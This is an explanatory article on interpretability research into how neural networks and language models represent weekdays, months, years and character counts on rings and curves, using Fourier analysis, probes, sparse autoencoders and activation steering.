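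Networks differ in how many frequencies they use. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starts, and each used three or four frequencies, which varied from run to run. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a network without attention that added modulo 23. Each of its 512 neurons responded to a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but most of the noise cancels when the network sums the signals, which He and colleagues compare to a majority vote.

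### Removing frequencies

Nanda and colleagues first checked the formula against the network's output scores, more than 1.4 million across all pairs and candidates. The sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in these scores. They also found that the output weights draw almost exclusively on ten directions in the neurons' activations, two for each frequency. Along each pair of directions, the activations closely follow the cosine and sine of w(a + b).

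They then changed the network and measured its *loss*, which is close to zero when the network gives the right answer a probability close to 1. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would result in a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss on test pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
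| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activations | 5.27 |

Removing everything except the five frequencies slightly improved the network, so the remainder was mostly noise. The network did worse than guessing when the ten directions were removed. The other four runs showed the same pattern, with losses between 6.5 and 11 after the important frequencies were removed. Removing any one of the five from the main network also raised its loss considerably, while removing an unimportant frequency did no harm.

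These ablations act on the neurons and the output scores, where the network already represents the sum. They are strong evidence that the network represents a + b as an angle and computes its answer from that angle. They test the rings for a and b in the embeddings less directly, and they don't show exactly how the network gets from those two rings to the sum.

Repeating the frequency test at different points in training also changed the explanation of grokking. The network built its Fourier mechanism gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while it still failed on the test pairs. It succeeded on them only in the next stage, as it discarded what it had memorised. The embeddings also became much more concentrated on a few frequencies then, which may be why Liu and colleagues saw no circle until the network generalised. If so, a PCA plot can miss a ring that a network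 has already begun to use.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a ring in the embeddings does not determine which algorithm the network uses. They trained two one-layer transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight and so cannot multiply a quantity from a by one from b. Both learned circular embeddings and answered every pair correctly.

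They concluded that the network with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which they called the *Clock* because it adds angles. They called the other network's method the *Pizza*. It takes the midpoint of the straight line between a and b, which lies inside the ring. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The bracketed term is a point on the ring at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front only changes the midpoint's distance from the centre or moves it to the opposite side. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to identify that line. The regions closest to each line form pairs of opposite slices, which give the algorithm its name.

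Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of the sum, and it also makes opposite sides of the centre equivalent, because twice half a turn is a full turn. The network can do this approximately without multiplying, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for these networks to compute. Their neurons output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, so two neurons with opposite inputs add up to an absolute value. The score for candidate c becomes

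|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are on the ring. With p = 7 at the lowest frequency, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both have the answer 2. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre, so the right answer scores 0.90, but for 6 and 3 the distance and score are only 0.22. If two numbers were exactly opposite, their midpoint would be the centre, which is on every line, so it wouldn't identify the answer. Other frequencies also help here. At frequency 2, the factor for 6 and 3 is 0.90.

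### Telling the two apart

Since both networks answer every pair correctly, Zhong and colleagues had to look for differences in how they reach the answer.

*Distance irrelevance* measures how much the correct answer's score depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of the score among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means the difference accounts for most of the variation, as expected if the network uses the Pizza algorithm. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

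*Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The two changes have the same effect in the Pizza, where only the midpoint matters, but in the Clock the effect of moving a depends on where b is. The similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention. The 99% is weaker evidence for the Pizza than it seems, because constant attention treats a and b almost identically by design.

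The most informative test reduced the embeddings to the plane of a single ring. With one ring, the constant-attention network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and it failed completely at certain values of a − b. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. With three rings, the network's accuracy rose to 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three rings, and its accuracy with one ring did not depend on a − b.

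The constant-attention network had three more rings, on which numbers that are nearly opposite on the main rings lie close together. These three rings alone gave 16.7% accuracy, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that they play little part in the final predictions. With all six rings, accuracy was 100%, so the extra three may still matter for difficult pairs.

The team then trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention. More attention favoured the Clock, though wider networks needed more of it before they switched. Many networks had no clear ring. Among one-layer transformers that answered every test pair correctly, only 34% met a strict criterion for circular embeddings. With two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. These results suggest that whether a circle appears depends considerably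 on the design of the network and how strictly one defines a circle, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes a two-dimensional circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

### A disc or a torus

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They look at the input to each neuron before it cuts off negative values, and group together the neurons with the same frequency. Their model of such a neuron's input is

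cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ can vary from neuron to neuron. The shape that the whole group traces over all pairs (a, b) depends on how the two phases are related.

If φ = ψ in every neuron, the input can be rewritten as

cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

Every neuron in the group then mixes the same two quantities, the coordinates of the sum of two points on a ring. The group's activations spread over a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the two phases are independent, the neurons mix four quantities: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The activations then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for a and another for b. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into the disc.

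Neither case produces the Clock's ring, in which all pairs with the same sum share a point. That ring requires products of cosines and sines, which this model of a neuron doesn't contain. This rules out the Clock only if the model is accurate, so the important evidence comes from trained networks.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied PCA to the two networks that Zhong's team had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both, the first two axes captured more than 99% of the variance within a frequency group, and the plot showed a disc. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side, four axes each captured about 25% of the variance, which corresponds to the torus. Across hundreds of trained networks, most neurons in the two attention designs responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the ring. Zhong's team had treated that kind of dependence on distance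 as a sign of the Pizza.

These results are good evidence that the supposed Clock networks have much more in common with Pizza networks than Zhong's team thought, but they do not establish that both designs use the same algorithm. In some neurons of networks with ordinary attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a term that depends on the summed angle, which the Clock requires. They compared the two designs on gradient symmetricity using a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.77, not far below the 0.97 between ordinary attention and a network that simply adds the embeddings. The disc also does not readily explain why Zhong's Clock network, when reduced to one ring, was equally accurate at every distance between a and b.

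A network with a torus can still find the answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network without attention, whose neurons have independent phases for a and b, gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. The different accounts therefore agree on rings at the input and something close to a ring at the output, but disagree about the shape in between, which a plot of the embeddings cannot show.

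### Why the result does not transfer by itself

The small networks learn only modular addition, and their training penalises large weights, which favours a compact method that works for every pair over memorising the answers. A language model learns to predict text, where day names appear in many sentences that involve no arithmetic. If it arranges the weekdays in a ring, the ring may therefore exist for a reason other than modular addition. The same caution applies to the helices on which some language models place numbers.

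Memorisation is also harder to rule out in a language model, because its training text may have included all 49 weekday sums. The main network of Nanda and colleagues correctly answered thousands of pairs that were not in its training data, which a table of memorised sums could not do.

The small networks were also unusually easy to study because researchers could run every possible input and knew which trigonometric terms a solution on a ring would need. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that analyzing one layer on one task took a lot of manual work, and they expect larger models to combine many more mechanisms.

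## Weekday and month circles in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama

Engels and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to show that a ring for a concept affects a language model's answers. Their paper, posted in 2024 and published at ICLR in 2025, covers GPT-2 small and the much larger Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They first searched GPT-2 and Mistral for rings without choosing a concept beforehand. Then they gave all three models calendar arithmetic problems, and in Mistral and Llama they moved activations around the ring to see whether the answers changed to match.

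### When a feature really has two dimensions

Two unrelated features don't form a single two-dimensional feature just because their points spread over a plane when you plot them against each other. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* only if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into simpler parts, and they consider two kinds of split.

A feature is *separable* if rotating its axes can make its coordinates statistically independent. The paper's example is the latitude and longitude of places named in a text. A feature is a *mixture* if it combines parts that are never active together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction, because a mention of a poodle would leave the directions for all other breeds at zero.

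A ring is neither, because its coordinates depend on each other however you turn the axes, and no straight line covers more than a small part of it. For example, on a circle of radius 1, a point with a horizontal coordinate of 0.6 must have a vertical coordinate of 0.8 or −0.8.

Real activations never meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores for points in a plane:

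- The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one coordinate tells you about the other. They tried 1,000 angles and kept the lowest value. A feature that splits into independent parts scores zero.
- The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line. "Close" means within a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. A high score suggests a mixture.

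Engels and colleagues report that the weekday points in GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits and 0.475. Seven equally common days in tight clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon would score 1.95 bits and 0.29. The second score would be 0.29 because a narrow band can cover at most two of the seven corners. The real points are less tidy, partly because points for the same day lie at different distances from the centre.

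Neither score depends on the order of the days, so both would stay the same if you shuffled the days among the corners of the heptagon. The scores can also mislead because they come from two-dimensional projections. If each day had its own direction and all seven were equally far apart, the days would form a mixture in the full space, but in a projection they could look like seven scattered dots that no band covers. A good score therefore marks a plane as worth checking for a ring, but doesn't show that the plane contains one.

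### Searching for rings without a concept in mind

The search relies on sparse autoencoders, which can add directions from their dictionary but not subtract them. Training penalises them for using many directions at once. To see how such autoencoders represent a ring, Engels and colleagues trained small ones on artificial points around a circle. An autoencoder with two directions had to use both for every point, plus a constant offset to centre the circle. One with ten directions spread them around the circle and used only some for each point. A large dictionary should therefore represent a ring with many directions, each similar to its neighbours.

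This suggests a three-step search:

1. Measure the cosine of the angle between directions in the dictionary, and group similar directions into clusters.
2. Run ordinary text through the model and the autoencoder. For each activation, keep only the contributions from one cluster, and skip activations that use none of its directions.
3. Apply PCA to these partial reconstructions, then inspect the plots or compute the two scores.

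In a test with two artificial circles in ten dimensions, the clusters matched the circles exactly, although the researchers had told the algorithm to look for two clusters.

In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters by eye. They found ordered rings for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. The rings were usually clearest on the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the cluster was active, which also set the radius of the ring, so they describe the full shape as closer to a cone.

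They then ranked all 1,000 clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. These ranks are high, but the researchers already knew which clusters they hoped to see near the top. When they combined the scores a second way, the weekdays came 8th, the years 12th and the months only 105th.

The calendar order is stronger evidence, especially for the twelve months. Both rings also appear in Mistral. Engels and colleagues trained autoencoders on Mistral with 65,536 directions each, too many for the clustering method they had used on GPT-2, so they linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected piece as a cluster. Layer 8 produced about 2,700 clusters, and they inspected around 2,000 of them. Besides the days and months, they found "weekend"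 between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

The researchers found no other clear examples in Mistral and say they don't know why. Such features may be rare, or most may need more than two dimensions. They may also have failed to recognise some, or the clustering may have missed them.

### What the clustering could have missed

Work from 2026 makes the last of these explanations more plausible. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a curved shape:

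- In *capture*, one small, fixed group of directions reconstructs every point on the shape. The group needs only as many directions as the flat space that contains the shape has dimensions, which is two for a circle.
- In *shattering*, each direction responds to its own stretch of the shape, so Monday and Tuesday would activate different directions.
- In *dilution*, many overlapping directions respond to each stretch, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

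Clustering by angle would find the ring in some of these dictionaries but not others. Seven directions spaced evenly around a plane have a cosine of 0.62 with their neighbours, which is above the cutoff of 0.5 used for Mistral, so they would stay linked. With five directions, the cosine falls to 0.31 and the search would miss the ring. Directions on a cone also share a component, which raises their cosines and makes them easier to link. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised autoencoder captures a circle if, among other conditions, every pair of directions in its dictionary has a cosine below 1/3. The search would miss a circle captured this way, because no pair would reach the cutoff.

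They trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Their weekday data were 420 prompts that combined a day with a time. Across the concepts they studied, reconstruction kept improving as they added directions well beyond the number that capture would need, so they concluded that the autoencoders were in the diluted regime. For the weekdays, individual directions responded to particular days, and the type of autoencoder affected the shape of the region each direction covered.

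Bhalla and colleagues then compared five ways of grouping directions, using the three most important directions for each of three concepts: days, colours and temperature. Two measures based on when directions are active separated the concepts most clearly, while the cosine between directions did not separate them. The first measure was the probability that one direction is active given that another is. The second came from an Ising model, which treats every direction as on or off and gives each pair a coupling that measures how one affects the chance of the other being on, given the state of all the rest. A strong negative coupling can be as informative as a positive one. For example, a "Monday" direction and a "Tuesday" direction may almost never be active together because they cover different parts of the same ring.

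The comparison used only nine directions, and taking three per concept may have made cosine similarity look less effective than it is. Three directions spaced evenly around a ring have a cosine of −0.5 with one another, even if the ring's full set of directions might form a chain in which each is close to the next. The result makes Engels and colleagues' short list poor evidence that such features are rare, but it does not cast doubt on the rings they found.

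Grouping by activity is also an incomplete solution. When Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model to search without labels, they recovered temperature, colours, political bias and an unexpected group related to uncertainty in scientific measurements, but they do not name weekdays among their successes. They call this kind of search a workaround, because many directions respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the pattern of activity. They also found that different autoencoders learned quite different individual directions, but that the shapes those directions jointly described were very similar.

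### GPT-2 has the rings but can't do the sums

Engels and colleagues tested calendar arithmetic with their 49 weekday prompts and 144 similar month prompts, which paired each month with each number from one to twelve, as in "Four months from January is". They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored highest among the seven days or twelve months.

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
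|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 did no better than chance at this arithmetic, although it has rings for both weekdays and months, so its rings did not come from an ability to do the arithmetic.

Mistral and Llama did badly on plain modular addition such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)". If they use the weekday ring for addition, they do not seem able to apply it to the same problem written in numbers.

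Mistral correctly answered all 14 prompts that added one or two days, but missed all seven that added seven days. Adding seven days gives the same weekday, which is one full turn of the ring. Of Mistral's 18 weekday errors, 13 were one day too early, and 17 of its 19 month errors were one month too early. A mechanism that rotated slightly too little around the ring would produce this pattern, but so would counting the starting day as day one.

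Llama's weekday errors look less like a faulty rotation. All 20 of its wrong answers were Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. Its answer was Tuesday for every offset from one to six days after Thursday, which is correct only for five days. Its only month error was January instead of February for nine months after May.

### Replacing the day on the ring

To test whether the models use the ring, Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the token for the starting day or month. They located the ring with their circular probe. In this probe, a matrix W reduces each activation x to five principal components, and a linear map P sends these to circle(α), the target point for day α.

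They then replaced the activation with a new one for a different day α′. Their equation for this step, as printed, is

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − x̄),

where x̄ is the average activation over all prompts and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which converts a displacement on the circle back into the five components. The formula cannot be right as it stands, because it subtracts a vector of 4,096 numbers from one of two. The average has to pass through the probe first:

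x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄).

With this correction, applying the probe to x* gives exactly circle(α′). In every direction outside the ring's plane, x* equals the average.

The new activation depends only on the new day. If the target is Thursday, all 42 prompts that start from another day receive the same vector at the day token. This removes any information the original activation held about the number, such as "two" or "five", so the model has to get the number from elsewhere, most obviously from the number's own token.

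Engels and colleagues tried six new days for each of the 49 weekday prompts and eleven new months for each of the 144 month prompts. They measured success by taking the logit of the original answer and subtracting the logit of the answer for the new day or month. *Logits* are the scores that a model converts into probabilities, so a negative difference means that the new answer is more likely than the original. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference on weekdays was −2.58. A difference of that size makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the original. The average does not show how often the new answer became the model's first choice.

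They compared the result with two other interventions. The first replaced the whole activation with the one from a prompt containing the new day. In early layers of both models, changing the ring worked almost as well as this, especially for weekdays. The second replaced only the first five principal components and usually worked less well than changing the ring.

Changing the ring's two dimensions worked better than changing five components that include them, but the two interventions treated the rest of the activation differently. When the researchers replaced the five components, they left the other 4,091 dimensions as they were, so any information there about the original day still favored the old answer. When they changed the ring, they set everything else to its average. The comparison therefore suggests that the activation also holds information about the day outside the five components,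 and that the model can use it. It doesn't show that the ring describes the day better than the five components do.

The intervention tests whether the ring alone is enough. Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation because other parts of it might feed backup mechanisms. None of their comparisons tests whether the model needs the ring, which would require removing only the ring and keeping everything else. Their abstract calls the circles "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks", a stronger claim than the test can support.

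### Off the circle, and in other layers

Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's layer-5 activations to points off the circle. They tried 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2, for sums of two to five days, and recorded the model's top answer at each point. The answer depended mainly on the angle, so they concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle.

That conclusion is sound but limited, because a model that treated the seven days as separate labels could give the same picture. Suppose a later layer computes a score for each day as a weighted sum of the two coordinates, then picks the highest. Doubling the radius doubles all seven scores and leaves their order unchanged, so the plane divides into seven wedges around the centre even though nothing in the model adds angles. Engels and colleagues also checked whether phrases such as "very early on Monday" fall between the days, which is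 evidence about whether the ring is continuous.

They also repeated the intervention with a circular probe fitted inside the plane that the autoencoder search had found from ordinary text at layer 8 of Mistral. The average logit difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probe based on the arithmetic prompts' own principal components. The plane found without arithmetic prompts therefore worked nearly as well on them, which connects the ring from ordinary text to the one in the arithmetic prompts.

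It also worked better in other layers. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave a difference of −2.32, but the circular probe trained at layer 8 gave 0.029. We would expect a value near zero if the intervention only erased the day, because each day serves equally often as the original and as the target. The layer-8 probe seems to have relied on directions that did not carry the day two layers earlier. Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have found a more "true" or at least more robust feature. The result comes from one concept in one model, so it is only a hint, but it is a warning that a probe can fit a circle well and still pick out a plane that fails in a nearby layer.

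### From the starting day to the answer

The intervention shows that the model uses the day represented on the ring, but not how it adds the number of days. Engels and colleagues patched individual components to find the ones that do the addition. Multilayer perceptrons first process the day and the number at their own tokens. Attention heads then copy information about both to the last token of the prompt. In Mistral, the day reaches the last token at around layers 15 to 17, after which changing it at its original token has little effect. Multilayer perceptrons at the last token then compute the answer at around layers 20 to 25.

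The evidence that attention only delivers the inputs comes from regression. For each model and task, Engels and colleagues picked the ten attention heads with the largest effects and tried to predict each head's output from the starting day and the number alone. For most of the heads before layer 25, adding the correct answer as a third predictor barely improved the prediction, so those heads were probably not carrying the answer.

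At the last token, the first two principal components show no obvious ring for the answer. The researchers used regression again, this time to subtract what the starting day and the number each explained. When they applied PCA to what remained at layer 25 of Mistral, the seven answers formed a clear ring. The subtraction did not create this ring, because each answer occurs once with every starting day and once with every number, and removing those two effects therefore leaves the differences between the seven answers' averages unchanged.

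Engels and colleagues suggest that the late layers may use something like the Clock or the Pizza, the two algorithms proposed for small networks. A ring for the starting day and another for the answer would fit this, but a model that had memorised all 49 sums could show the same two rings. It would still have to represent the answer before producing it, and if it tends to place weekdays in a ring, the answers would form one too. Engels and colleagues did not find neurons in Mistral or Llama that carry the summed angle, although Nanda and colleagues had found such neurons in their small network. Later work on months in Llama points to addition in base 10 instead.

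## Years, dates and character counts: ordered curves

Besides weekdays and months, Engels and colleagues found the years of the twentieth century on what looked like a ring in GPT-2. But years do not repeat, and a closed ring would put 1999 next to 1900. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted the same activations in three dimensions instead of two and saw a single line of points that winds through all three dimensions.

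In *ordinal geometry*, values lie in order along a curve whose ends do not join. Researchers have found such curves for calendar years, the release dates of songs and films, and the number of characters in a line of text. The evidence that a model uses the curve is very good for character counts but much weaker for years in GPT-2.

### Why the curve bends

Modell and colleagues explain the bending by what later layers can read from an activation. Most operations in a layer start by taking weighted sums of the activation's numbers. A straight line would be enough to store the order of the years, but no weighted sum could then be highest for the 1950s. If z is a year's position on the line, from 0 for 1900 to 1 for 1999, every weighted sum is a constant plus a multiple of z, so it is either the same for every year or highest at one end of the century.

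If one direction in the activations holds z, the year's position in the century on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second direction holds z², the years lie on a parabola instead of a line. Later layers can then take the weighted sum 4z − 4z², which is 0 at both ends of the century and 1 in the middle. Each further power of z adds a dimension to the curve and lets later layers read a more detailed function of the year. A network could also compute such functions from z alone with a few extra neurons, so the curve is convenient but not necessary.

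*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a second reason, from a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. The model has to tell apart about 150 counts despite noise, so neighbouring counts must be a minimum distance apart. If they all lay along one direction from the origin, the activation for 150 would have to be far longer than the activation for 1. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before a layer uses them, which leaves only their directions. A straight line spans less than 180 degrees as seen from the origin, so 150 counts would be less than 1.2 degrees apart on average. A curve that winds through several dimensions has room for wider gaps.

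Giving each count its own dimension would separate the counts completely, but it would take 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore see the curve as a compromise between separating the counts and using few dimensions. To work out its expected shape, they started with points around a circle, each similar to its near neighbours and at right angles to the rest, then kept only the five dimensions that best preserved these similarities. Distant points were then no longer at right angles. As two points got further apart, their cosine similarity fell below zero and then rose above it again, and the curve itself had ripples.

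In a simulation confined to three dimensions, the rippled curve looked like the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues recognised the same shape in Modell's plots of colours, dates and years. We should be careful about reading much into this shape, because any set of values that resemble only their near neighbours could produce it.

### When path length measures the concept

Modell and colleagues give a mathematical account of what it means for a curve to represent years. They define a concept as a *metric space*, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For years, the distance can be the number of years between them. For dates, it is the number of days between them by the shorter way around the calendar, so 31 December is one day from 1 January.

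Their *continuous correspondence hypothesis* is that a continuous, one-to-one map φ sends each value z of a concept to a vector φ(z) of length 1. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the inverse map is continuous too, so the set of vectors has the same topology as the set of values. An interval becomes a curve that neither crosses itself nor closes up, and a circle becomes a loop. But if we define the concept as seven separate weekdays, the hypothesis predicts only seven separate points.

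This hypothesis preserves the order of the years but not the distances between them, because a curve can stretch without breaking. Modell and colleagues therefore add a second hypothesis. For values that are close together, the cosine similarity of their vectors depends only on the distance d between the values:

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d²),

where g is a smooth function that decreases from g(0) = 1. They don't need to know anything else about g.

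To see what follows, take two vectors u and v of length 1. The squared distance between them is

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos(u, v).

When d is small, g(d²) is approximately 1 − cd², where c = −g′(0) is positive. Substituting this for the cosine gives |u − v|² ≈ 2cd², so the distance between the two vectors is about √(2c) times the distance between the two values.

Now divide a long path into many short steps and add them up. The error in each step is at most proportional to the square of its size, so the total error disappears as the steps get shorter. This gives the theorem:

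length of the path on the manifold = √(2c) × length of the path in the concept.

For example, suppose each year's vector has length 1 and consecutive years have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Each step then has length √0.02 ≈ 0.14, and the path from 1900 to 1999 has length 14. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the straight-line distance between 1900 and 1999 is a poor measure of how many years separate them.

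For Isomap's path lengths to measure distances in the concept, the theorem requires a one-year step to have the same length everywhere on the curve. If recent years are more spread out than early ones, Isomap can still recover the order, but equal distances on its map won't correspond to equal numbers of years. The theorem also applies only to the part of an activation that represents the concept, scaled to length 1. Distances computed from whole activations include differences unrelated to the year.

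### Testing the theory on years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues tested the order of the years in activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part related to years, as Engels and colleagues had done, and scaled each activation to length 1. They linked every point to its 10 nearest neighbours, the smallest number that gave a connected graph, and ranked the points by path length from the average activation for 1900.

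The ranking matched calendar order almost perfectly. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.97, so about 98.5% of pairs were in the right order, ignoring ties, and Spearman's was over 0.99. This is also good evidence against a closed ring, because on an evenly spaced ring the shortest path from 1900 would get longer until about 1950 and then shorter again, and the correlation would be close to zero.

Path lengths along the curve did not match the gaps between years, because recent years were further apart on the curve than early ones. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), because GPT-2 came out in 2019. On this scale, the ten years from 1989 to 1999 are 4.6 times as long as the ten years from 1900 to 1910. Path lengths along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances on the new scale.

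The second result is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears from the number alone. Any open curve perfectly matches some definition of distance between years, because that distance can be defined as length along the curve, and Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithm after the ordinary distance had failed. Still, the close fit of such a simple formula is informative.

For dates and colours, they used an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. The dates from "1st January" to "31st December" formed a loop, and path lengths along it had a correlation of 0.97 with ordinary calendar distance. Colour names also formed a loop, in the order of the colour wheel, but their distances gave only weak support for the theory.

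In both cases, the distances fitted only after Modell and colleagues reduced the vectors to a few principal components, so the results describe only a selected part of each vector. Modell and colleagues doubt that the discarded components are mostly noise, since these often show clear structure. They also warn that their graphs are prone to false shortcuts, which researchers often have to remove by hand.

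Replotting the weekday and month rings from layer 8 of Mistral showed that they extend into a third dimension. The points form the familiar circles on the first two principal components, but they also move up and down along the third as they go around. Differences in how strongly the concept is active can't explain this movement, because scaling the activations to length 1 removes those differences. A probe that looks for a flat circle may therefore find only part of the shape, and an experiment that moves activations within the circle's plane may miss information that the model stores outside it.

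### Finding a curve in a crowded activation

The activation for a song title contains much more than the year of its release. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces a method for isolating the curve without a sparse autoencoder. It assumes *superposition*, which here means that the model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors:

x = φ(z) + η.

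Here x is the whole activation, φ(z) is the point on the curve for year z, and η is everything else.

An ordinary probe tries to predict the year itself. Modell's *Manifold Probe* instead searches for whichever functions of the year a linear probe can predict best:

1. Find a smooth function f(z) and a weighted sum w·x + b that match each other as closely as possible. The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise the method could choose f = 0 and match it perfectly.
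2. Repeat this to find more functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. For each function fₖ, use regression to find the direction uₖ in which activations move as fₖ increases. The estimated curve is φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

The weights w are for reading a function of the year from an activation, while the directions u are for changing it. Yao and colleagues had warned that the two need not be the same.

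The method works because averaging all activations for the same year leaves φ(z) plus a constant, as long as η is independent of the year. Real data are unlikely to meet this condition exactly. For example, most disco songs date from the 1970s, so part of the probe's apparent year signal could come from genre.

Modell tried the method on Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. In every layer, the function that the probe predicted best was close to the year itself, but the probe could also predict other functions. The five best functions at layer 16, rotated to make them easier to interpret, roughly separated the decades. The probe explained between 34% and 44% of the variance in each rotated function on works it was not trained on. When Modell applied the method to places in the United States, many of the functions picked out individual states, which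 no weighted sum of latitude and longitude could do.

Modell tested whether the model uses the curve by asking for the release dates of 1,400 works and steering the model's activations. At the last token of each title, he added 100 times φ(z) for a target year z, using the first three dimensions of the curve. He repeated this at each layer for 70 target years and measured the probability that the model would name a year within two years of the target.

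Steering made the model more likely to name the target year. It worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, became much less effective after layer 15 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except when Modell steered it towards the 1950s. These results are good evidence that the model uses information along the curve. But Modell compared steered runs only with unsteered ones, not with runs steered along a straight line, so we can't tell how much the bending matters.

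The Manifold Probe also needs a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models. With smaller datasets, such as the 49 weekday prompts, researchers may first have to reduce the activations with PCA.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Some texts, such as old emails and source code, have a maximum line length. To predict where a line will end, a language model needs the number of characters already in the line, the maximum line length and the length of the next word. The input doesn't include these lengths, because the model receives each token only as an arbitrary number.

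Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line has 42 so far: "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which takes up ten characters with the space and full stop, so the model has to start a new line, whereas a shorter word such as "tin" would fit.

A linear probe after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, even though the model stores the count along a curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. It took six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance, and in the first three the averages formed a twisting curve that resembled a helix. The linear probe had found only one of the functions that can be read from this curve. Gurnee and colleagues had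 started the project with such probes and made little progress, partly because they did not yet know which quantities to look for.

A sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, divided the curve among ten directions. Each direction was active for its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges widened as the counts increased. Bhalla and colleagues would call this shattering. Together, the ten directions reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks.

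The model also represents the maximum line length on a curve, at the token that marks the end of a line. It compares the two curves through attention. An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and each earlier token's activation by another. It then takes the dot product of the two results, and a larger dot product makes the head copy more information from that earlier token.

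A circle is the simplest way to see why a curve helps here. Put the character count i at the angle wi and the line length k at the angle wk. If the head rotates the count by a further angle wε, the dot product is

cos(w(i + ε − k)),

which is largest when the line length is ε more than the count. The Clock algorithm uses the same kind of expression to compare a sum with each possible answer. If both numbers lay on a straight line through the origin, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which simply grows with both and does not indicate when they are close.

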